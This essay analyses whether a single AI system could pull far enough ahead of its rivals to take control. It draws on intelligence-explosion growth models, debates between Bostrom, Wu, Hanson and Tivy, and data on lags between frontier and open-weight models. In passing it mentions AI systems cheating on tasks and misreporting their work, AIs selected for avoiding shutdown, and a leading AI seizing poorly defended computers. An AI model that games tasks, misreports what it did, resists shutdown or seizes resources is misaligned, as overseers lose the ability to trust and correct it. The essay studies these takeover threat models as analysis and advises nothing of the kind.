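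An AI system might also improve faster by rewriting the software around its trained model, or by learning new skills while working, instead of waiting for developers to train a replacement. Its progress might eventually level off, but only after it had become capable enough to defeat anyone who had not reached the same level.

Wu adds that developers can deny a system access to the internet or prohibit some actions in its code, and that it still needs people to maintain its machines and a lot of electricity to run. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. A large company or a state could easily supply that much power.

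Shortages of chips and power would slow the followers as well as the leader, so they give a follower time to catch up only if it can get the chips and power it needs. In the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that the first AI to take over poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. In a shortage, a leader that secured most of the available hardware might win slowly, because its rivals couldn't build more. Physical limits and slow training are therefore good reasons to doubt a victory within days, but much weaker reasons to expect several systems to last.

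### Four arguments that fall short of certainty

Wu's 2022 dissertation takes four arguments for a single winner and tries to show that none of them makes one inevitable.

| Why one system would win | Why it might not, according to Wu |
|---|---|
| A system with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take control. | A system with several goals might do better by some other plan, and no system may ever have such an advantage. |
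| The leader avoids the inefficiencies of human organisations, becomes superintelligent quickly and disables its rivals. | Takeoff may be slow. Systems just short of superintelligence may be able to resist, and the leader may not know about secret projects. |
| The leader keeps its secrets, and rivals lose time switching to its methods even if they learn them. | Rivals can make discoveries of their own, and the leader may slow down as improvements become harder. |
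| A breakthrough gives one system overwhelming power, as ships and guns gave Europeans power over other peoples. | Other researchers share much of the knowledge behind the breakthrough, and turning it into power takes time. |

Wu illustrates the last objection with nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. During such a delay, rivals need only acquire enough technology to stop the leader from conquering them, which Wu thinks usually takes less time than acquiring the means to conquer.

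This is the most useful of Wu's objections because it could protect even a rival that was well behind. But it depends on defence being easier than attack, and the example comes from a time when human engineers had to do all the work between the discovery and the bomb. AI systems could speed up that work for both the leader and its rivals, and nobody knows who would gain more.

Wu gives two more reasons to expect lasting competition. First, if the first self-improving AI needs only a few simple principles, small teams or even individuals could build one, perhaps secretly, and a leader would struggle to suppress them all. Second, different developers might keep selecting systems that avoid being switched off, and so end up with AIs of similar ability and behaviour. Someone who expects one winner can reply that simple principles would also let the first team move very fast, before others had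 found them, and that one system can be far better at surviving than another even if both have a drive to survive.

Wu concludes from this that nobody should neglect the possibility of competition among multiple AIs. Bostrom could accept this modest conclusion, since he claims only that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. Showing that each argument can fail doesn't establish how often all of them would fail.

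### Uniting against the leader

Even if the largest system grew faster than any of its rivals, they might still stop it by working together. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, more land brings more people and more science, which bring stronger armies and still more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents therefore usually keeps getting further ahead, but human opponents often ally against the leader when they see that the leader would otherwise win.

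Suppose that whoever has more resources wins a conflict and takes everything the loser had. A leader starts with 30% of the world's resources, and four rivals have 17.5% each. The leader can defeat any one of them, but not two together, since two have 35%. If the others stand by while it defeats the first, it has 47.5%, and the remaining three can stop it only if all of them join in. After a second victory it has 65%, and the last two rivals cannot stop it even together.

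European states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries often formed coalitions against the strongest power. In ancient China, rival states repeatedly allied against the state of Qin, but Qin broke up the alliances and had conquered all six of its main rivals by 221 BC. AI systems might negotiate much faster than ambassadors who travelled by horse. But they might also have less time, if the leader were doubling its power every few weeks, and they would need to know which system was the leader.

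Hanson thinks people already restrain powerful organisations through law, competition, social norms and politics. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and, he would say, smarter than most individuals, but none has destroyed the world, and smaller ones often thrive without being absorbed by larger ones. If an organisation harms others, they can sue it, stop dealing with it or keep it out of political alliances. He sees no reason why these methods must stop working when organisations contain advanced AI.

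He admits that they sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions, and that they might not restrain a system that had quickly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The comparison is also weaker if, as Bostrom argues, an AI system could grow without the bureaucracy and disloyalty that hold back large organisations.

Even a coalition that stops the leader may not preserve several independent powers, because its members could agree on common rules and enforce them so thoroughly that they became a singleton in Bostrom's sense. That would depend on how well AI systems could bargain and check one another's promises. If they instead stayed separate long enough to settle different parts of space, the division might become permanent, because attacking across such distances could be very hard. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop its rivals from launching anything, perhaps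 for thousands of years.

### Diverse teams under one owner

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that groups of AI agents that think differently from one another are more likely to make major scientific advances than one superintelligent agent. Such groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They can also give cautious work to some members and risky ideas to others, so no single agent has to be good at both.

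Research on stomach ulcers is an example of settling on an answer too early. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and one influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. If everyone had followed the early evidence in the same way, they might never have found the answer.

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a diverse group can be expected to do better than a group of the best individual problem solvers. The problem has to be hard enough that individuals get stuck, and the members have to get stuck in different places. Singer and Garzino Demo expect even advanced AI models to meet these conditions. Their evidence comes mostly from human science and simulations, so it doesn't show how far the result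 would apply to a superintelligence that rarely got stuck.

The argument doesn't require the members of the group to be rivals. Singer and Garzino Demo describe teams that run on one underlying model with different instructions, and teams in which a managing agent assigns the work and combines the results. The winner of a contest could use such a team itself. They warn that a model criticising its own work tends to share the blind spots that caused the mistake, so they would also vary the training data and the basic design. One owner could do that too, as long as such different agents kept serving the same goals.

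### Keeping a winner in one piece

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, thinks a single winner would not last. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that minds and political orders hold together only loosely, mostly when they need to act against something outside themselves. A system that had defeated every rival would have no such threat, so its parts would begin to compete for control, and the system would lose both its unity and its original goals.

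Tivy expects division even if all the parts start with the same values. A very large system has to split its work among specialised parts, and each needs resources. The system also has to choose between plans it can't fully compare in advance. Tivy's example is a choice between an industrial economy and one built on self-replicating nanotechnology. The system might have to build some of each to find out which works better, and the two would then compete for space and materials.

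An AI's goals may stop making sense as the world changes. Tivy points out that Americans still value liberty, but that the idea is harder to apply than it was in the eighteenth century, partly because of its success. An AI that transformed the world much faster would face a more severe version of this problem.

Tivy also cites mathematical limits on self-knowledge, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, tried for years to design an agent that could provably keep its goals and cooperate with its copies. Tivy takes their failure as a sign that the task may be impossible. But the theorems limit what a system can prove about itself in general, and don't stop it from keeping its parts under control well enough for most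 purposes, just as programmers can write reliable software without solving the halting problem.

An AI system would also have ways of preventing revolt that no human ruler has. Yudkowsky noted that it could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can also survive considerable internal conflict. Tivy himself accepts that a singleton would probably result if somebody solved the problem of stability.

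Even if Tivy is right that a winner must break apart, it might destroy its rivals long before then, and the systems that followed would all be its own fragments. Tivy also does not expect the break-up to save people. He thinks that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, humanity will become extinct whether or not a single system ever rules.

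## How fast one system could pull ahead

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how much an AI system can improve in that time. If progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research, a developer slightly ahead could end up with a system that no rival, and perhaps no coalition, could resist. If progress stays steady, the lead will matter no more later than it does now. Economists and AI researchers have built models of this, and since 2025 they have had some data to test the models with, though most of it is rough.

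### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their systems by adding chips and by making better use of the chips they have. Recent work on the intelligence explosion mostly concerns better use of existing chips, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas adding chips requires years of manufacturing and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

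Whether progress accelerates when AI works on its own successors depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability means how much useful AI work a developer gets out of a fixed set of chips, and cumulative effort means all the research done on the software so far.

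If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, each doubling of capability doubles the research done each month. But cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup> for each doubling of capability, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. Since that research is done twice as fast, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

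If r is 1, the larger workforce offsets the harder research, and capability keeps doubling at a steady rate. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so if the first takes 4 months, the next two take 8 and 16. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so the first four take 4, 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months.

### What a four-month lead would be worth

For example, if r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, any number of doublings takes no more than about 19.4 months in total, so the formula gives infinite capability at that point. Nobody expects this to happen; something the formula leaves out must limit growth before then.

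A hypothetical follower goes through the same stages four months later. In the table, the leader's capability at month 0 is defined as 1.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 18 | 4.9 | 3.7 times |
| 15 | 86 | 12.3 | 7 times |
| 18 | 2,720 | 47 | 58 times |

The advantage roughly doubles in the first year and then grows about sixteenfold in the next six months, although the lag never changes. Bostrom's six-month example works the same way. If capability kept doubling every four months, the leader would always be twice as capable as the follower. If r were 0.5, the leader would be only a third more capable by month 12.

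The illustration assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r stays constant, that neither developer runs short of chips for experiments, and that the follower can't copy anything. If copying had cut the follower's lag to one month by month 18, the leader's advantage would be about 5 times instead of 58.

An advantage of 58 times means the follower would need 58 times as many chips to get the same amount of work from its AI. It doesn't mean the leader would be 58 times as likely to win a conflict. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes models of this type as models of an efficiency explosion, because they track how much AI labour there is rather than how intelligent it is. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

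### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, makes this comparison for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The illustration above gives almost the same result, with a tenfold speedup after about 17 months.

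This calculation may make the estimates look much more certain than they are. Ho and Whitfill stress that their ranges fall on both sides of 1, and that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

Economists at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and at several universities give a different estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, so a developer needs a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level. It assumes that research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the boundary between steady growth and an explosion. It also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year if one counts every stage of building a model. With the same growth in inputs,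 r would then be about 2.1. Which outcome the model predicts therefore depends on how one measures past progress.

The best-known sceptical case, which concerns diminishing returns, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of an explosion seriously but list his article among what may be the strongest arguments against it. The history of computer hardware, agriculture and drug development supports his premise that ideas become harder to find, since keeping up the same rate of progress in these fields has required more and more researchers.

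However, progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. In the illustration, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before, but progress still speeds up because the AI workforce doubles. The fields with the clearest record of diminishing returns relied on people, whose numbers don't double whenever their research succeeds. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation at the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. So evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't alone rule out an explosion. Thorstad's objection is strongest if r is below 1, or if research depends on something that AI labour can't replace.

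### Chips for experiments

Computing power is the most obvious possible limit. AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work, and the rest for final training runs. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their tests.

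How bad the queue would be depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing and measuring what they achieve, which would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or twice both.

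As companies train larger models, they may also need larger experiments to find out what works on them. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether experiments must grow that much. Small experiments can miss what happens in large models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success, and better methods might let them extrapolate further.

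Algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Some research finds that progress in the initial training of language models has been faster at the largest scale, at about 2.5 times a year, than at small scale, at about 1.5 times. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too. They also suggest a less limiting explanation, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and might otherwise have found other kinds.

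If experiments are the bottleneck, the outcome depends much more on how many chips each developer has. A leader with better software but fewer chips could lose ground to a follower that can run more experiments.

### Growth spurts

AI may speed up some parts of the research and leave others unchanged. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, since progress accelerates for a while and is then limited by the part that hasn't changed. Some improvements are also close to their limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can't become more than twice as efficient.

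AI will probably help AI research most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as in making a model run faster on the same chips. Checking whether a new basic design is better takes longer. An AI system could therefore become very good at mathematics and optimising code without improving nearly as much at tasks that are hard to score. In a contest for control, the leading system might have a large advantage in software but only a slight one in diplomacy or manufacturing. Narrow progress could still lead to broader gains, for example if a system built to win benchmarks discovered a way for models to keep learning while they worked.

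Data could also make progress uneven. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can change some training code and see whether the results improve. Biology suits it less, because many answers require slow experiments on living things.

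### The shortest possible round

The formula with r treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A researcher has to design a change, retrain or adjust the model, and test it before the improved model can start on the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and compares it to the delay in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI, a round might take seconds if it involves rewriting the software around a model, months if it involves better initial training, or decades if it involves inventing a new way to manufacture chips.

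Capability can become infinite by some date, as it does in the illustration, only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before it. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. This can't happen if rounds have a minimum length. Ord proves that it also can't happen if rounds shrink towards zero too slowly, for instance if the tenth takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, and no gain per round is large enough to change this.

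Initial training runs can take three months or more. Forethought thinks they need not stop the acceleration, because better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient and could keep shortening them. Ord agrees that rounds could become much shorter but thinks it highly unlikely that they could become arbitrarily short.

His argument rules out infinite growth, but not growth that would look almost the same to a rival. If each round took a fixed three months but squared the system's capability on some scale, a system that started the year at 2 would end it at 65,536. He also notes that progress could be dangerously fast even if the curve kept its shape, for instance if AI research ran ten times as fast.

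Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Capability first grows at the pace that human researchers can manage. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady rate, and it finally levels off as the system runs out of improvements.

A minimum round length would limit the gap between two systems. Suppose, in the illustration, that no doubling could take less than a month. A four-month lead could then be worth at most four doublings, a factor of 16. If the explosion ended at the same limit for both systems, the follower would reach it four months after the leader, and the advantage would disappear. The leader would have to stop its rival before then. But the two might stop improving at different levels, since Ord thinks a particular type of chip, a particular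 type of algorithm or a lack of training data could each end an explosion well short of the limits of intelligence.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI systems already do a large share of the work in the companies that build them. At Anthropic, they wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI carried out 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

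AI systems are getting better at judgement as well as code. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its 2025 models chose better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, chose better 64% of the time. But AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

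None of this shows how much faster AI is improving. Code is only one input to research, and a company can produce far more of it without a matching increase in discoveries. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, even though AI took over most of the coding in that time.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much AI would have to help with research before the loop could sustain itself, meaning that progress accelerates without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about four and a half points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those points at least double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about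 15%.

They then compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At the time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

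The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the human tasks within it, because some of it is waiting for computers. All of this suggests that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period.

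The 15% threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If research inputs have grown faster than the calculation assumes, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests they may have since, the threshold would be above 15%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation, so this isn't independent confirmation.

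Better data would help, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will explode or that it won't, unless one assumes that the same formula will keep applying. The same progress in AI research could also look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Ord suggests that companies also report how long their rounds of improvement take, which would give outsiders earlier warning that the leader was about to pull away.

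### From hours to decades

Faster AI research doesn't automatically make everything else faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI labour grows about 25-fold a year, because each year developers have 2.5 times as many chips for running models and can do ten times as much with each chip. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

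This argument doesn't depend on r being above 1, but it does depend on current trends roughly continuing until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 before reaching limits such as the supply of power. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

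Many AI researchers consider such speeds possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Forecasters whom METR consulted in August 2025 were more doubtful about a related question. Experts gave a 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records an 8% chance, that effective computing, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

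| Expected pace | Who defends it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion in weeks or hours | Yudkowsky, in 2008 | An AI can redesign itself without waiting for new chips, long training runs or many experiments. |
| AI progress ten times as fast after about 18 months | Chan and colleagues, as a conditional calculation | AI does all AI research, r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else holds it back. |
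| A century of technology in under ten years | MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI labour keeps growing far faster than human labour after it reaches human level. |
| A transition of roughly a decade | Hanson | Past changes in economic growth are a good guide, and innovations keep spreading between competitors. |
| No explosion, with progress continuing over decades | Sceptics such as Thorstad | Ideas get harder to find, or bottlenecks tighten, faster than AI can add researchers. |

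The estimates measure different things, so a system could be far ahead by one measure and only slightly by another. For example, an AI might improve its own software a thousandfold in a year while armies and factories changed at their usual speed.

People's decisions are also hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Governments able to stop a leading AI developer might need longer than that to agree that it was in the lead.

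## How large the leads between AI systems have been

Since March 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4 has held first place among language models for longer than the six-month lead in Bostrom's example. It led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

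These figures treat each model separately, so a model's lead ends even when the same company's newer model overtakes it. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's o1 in December, but the company's combined lead lasted 194 days. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. Another edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Both differences are well within the margin of error, and Epoch notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

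Frequent releases also shorten each model's time in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that new leaders now arrive sooner but improve less on the previous one. If a company releases an upgrade every month instead of every six months, none of its models will lead for long, even if no rival gets closer.

The leading American companies seem to be close together, though. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But in Anthropic's own results, Gemini scored higher on one benchmark, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

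### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of lag concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test favors open-weight models, because one counts as level with the leading model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples Epoch uses to estimate uncertainty.

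The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how well AI models can hack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes its two tests: a set of 70 separate tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attack because it covers fewer scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills.

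Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures, counting the days between when a closed model first reaches a score and when an open-weight model matches it.

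| Follower | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average, or 6 if the follower's score must be higher | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, June 2026 | 70 hacking tasks | About 4 months | The Decoder |
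| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | About 7 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3, its successor | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 4 November 2026 | General capability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, 1 December 2026 | General capability | 175 days | Raschka |

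A model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because 29 days had passed since its release and nobody had released a better open-weight model. The measured lag will therefore be smaller just after a release than just before the next one.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months at hacking for most of 2025, and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Epoch's average lag for general capability rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

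In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a trend line from the Artificial Analysis index and found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted this, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model's lag, on a related index, was still 93 days. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's example is a reason not to rely on such extrapolations.

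### How followers catch up

Developers who are behind learn a lot from published research. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step, and its developers trained it with low-precision arithmetic to save computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) notes that public technical reports describe both techniques, and cites a reported training cost of under $6 million for R1. That figure is a poor guide to the full cost of catching up, since developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs.

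Followers can also train their models on a rival's output, which developers call distillation. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The accusations don't establish how much of K3's ability came from copying. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose sales.

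Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired people from competitors to work there. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about as well on Epoch's index as the leading model of December 2025. The hiring may explain part of this recovery, but Meta also had plenty of money and chips.

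A follower that stole a model's weights could match that model almost at once, but there is little public evidence about such thefts. In early 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had begun offering them to researchers. LLaMA was not the leading model, so the leak is weak evidence of how well the leaders protect theirs. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup lists at least 64 AI chips. Stealing weights would not give the thief the methods and staff needed to build the next model.

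Open release lets anyone get a model's weights legally, but companies often keep the weights of their best models private. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, without publishing its weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of its later model, Muse Spark. If more companies do the same, developers that are behind will have to rely more on their own research.

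### How leaders pull away

The cost of training limits how many companies can compete for first place. Grogan gives estimates of about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. A few cloud companies own much of the computing power that the leading developers rent, and they have also invested in those developers. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic, though it builds competing models.

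This concentration could help or hinder a single winner. A developer backed by a cloud company can train models that almost nobody else could afford, but it could lose its lead if that company cut it off. Because there are several large cloud companies, no one developer can easily buy up all the chips. Chinese developers have a further disadvantage, because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy.

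More computing power hasn't guaranteed first place. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used seven or eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points more. In April 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost equalled GPT-5's score with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training computation. DeepSeek had the benefit of eight more months of research, so the comparison suggests that matching an old model takes much less computation than building it first. It doesn't show that DeepSeek could have overtaken the leaders of April 2026 with so little computation.

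Computing power also determines how much work a developer can get from a finished model. If two companies have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Lags based on the largest open-weight models therefore understate how far behind someone with little hardware would be.

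Leaders can use revenue to buy more computing power. Between May and September 2025, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though open-weight models were eight of the ten most used there in August 2026. Grogan reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate tripled from about $3 billion in May 2025 to $9 billion at the end of the year. He also emphasises that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was profitable and that both needed large new investments to keep going, so their spending could fall if investors lost confidence.

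AI systems that help to build their successors could give a leader a more durable advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) note that this could turn a small initial lead into a much larger one. If AI were already speeding up development mainly inside the leading companies, the followers' lag would probably be growing. It has not clearly grown in Raschka's figures, where open releases have mostly been two to six months behind since 2024. But followers can use AI for research too, and a constant lag in time can still become a growing gap in ability if progress accelerates.

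### Leads that the public can't see

All these comparisons use the date when people outside the company could first use a model. But companies often have models for months before releasing them, and sometimes they never offer them to everyone. On 20 December 2024, about two weeks after releasing o1, OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, but it didn't release o3 until 16 April 2025. So when o1 lost first place on Epoch's index in March 2025, OpenAI had already shown a better model that the index did not yet include.

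In 2026 companies kept more of their strongest systems from the general public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had similarly strong cyber abilities.

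The lead may have been longer than five months. That figure counts from the announcement, and Anthropic must have had a working model before then. Z.ai may also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before publishing it, which would make the lead shorter. The actual lead is the public lead plus the time the leader waits before release, minus the time the follower waits. For example, if the public lead is two months, and the leader waited four months and the follower didn't wait, the actual lead is six months.

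Public release dates can even put competitors in the wrong order. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and keeps it private until June, while a rival finishes an equally capable one in April and releases it immediately. Outsiders will think the rival is two months ahead, although it is three months behind. The first company can also use its model for research while it is private.

Delays among followers have the opposite effect. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights come out, so his lags may overstate how far behind some developers are. According to @IT, developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1.

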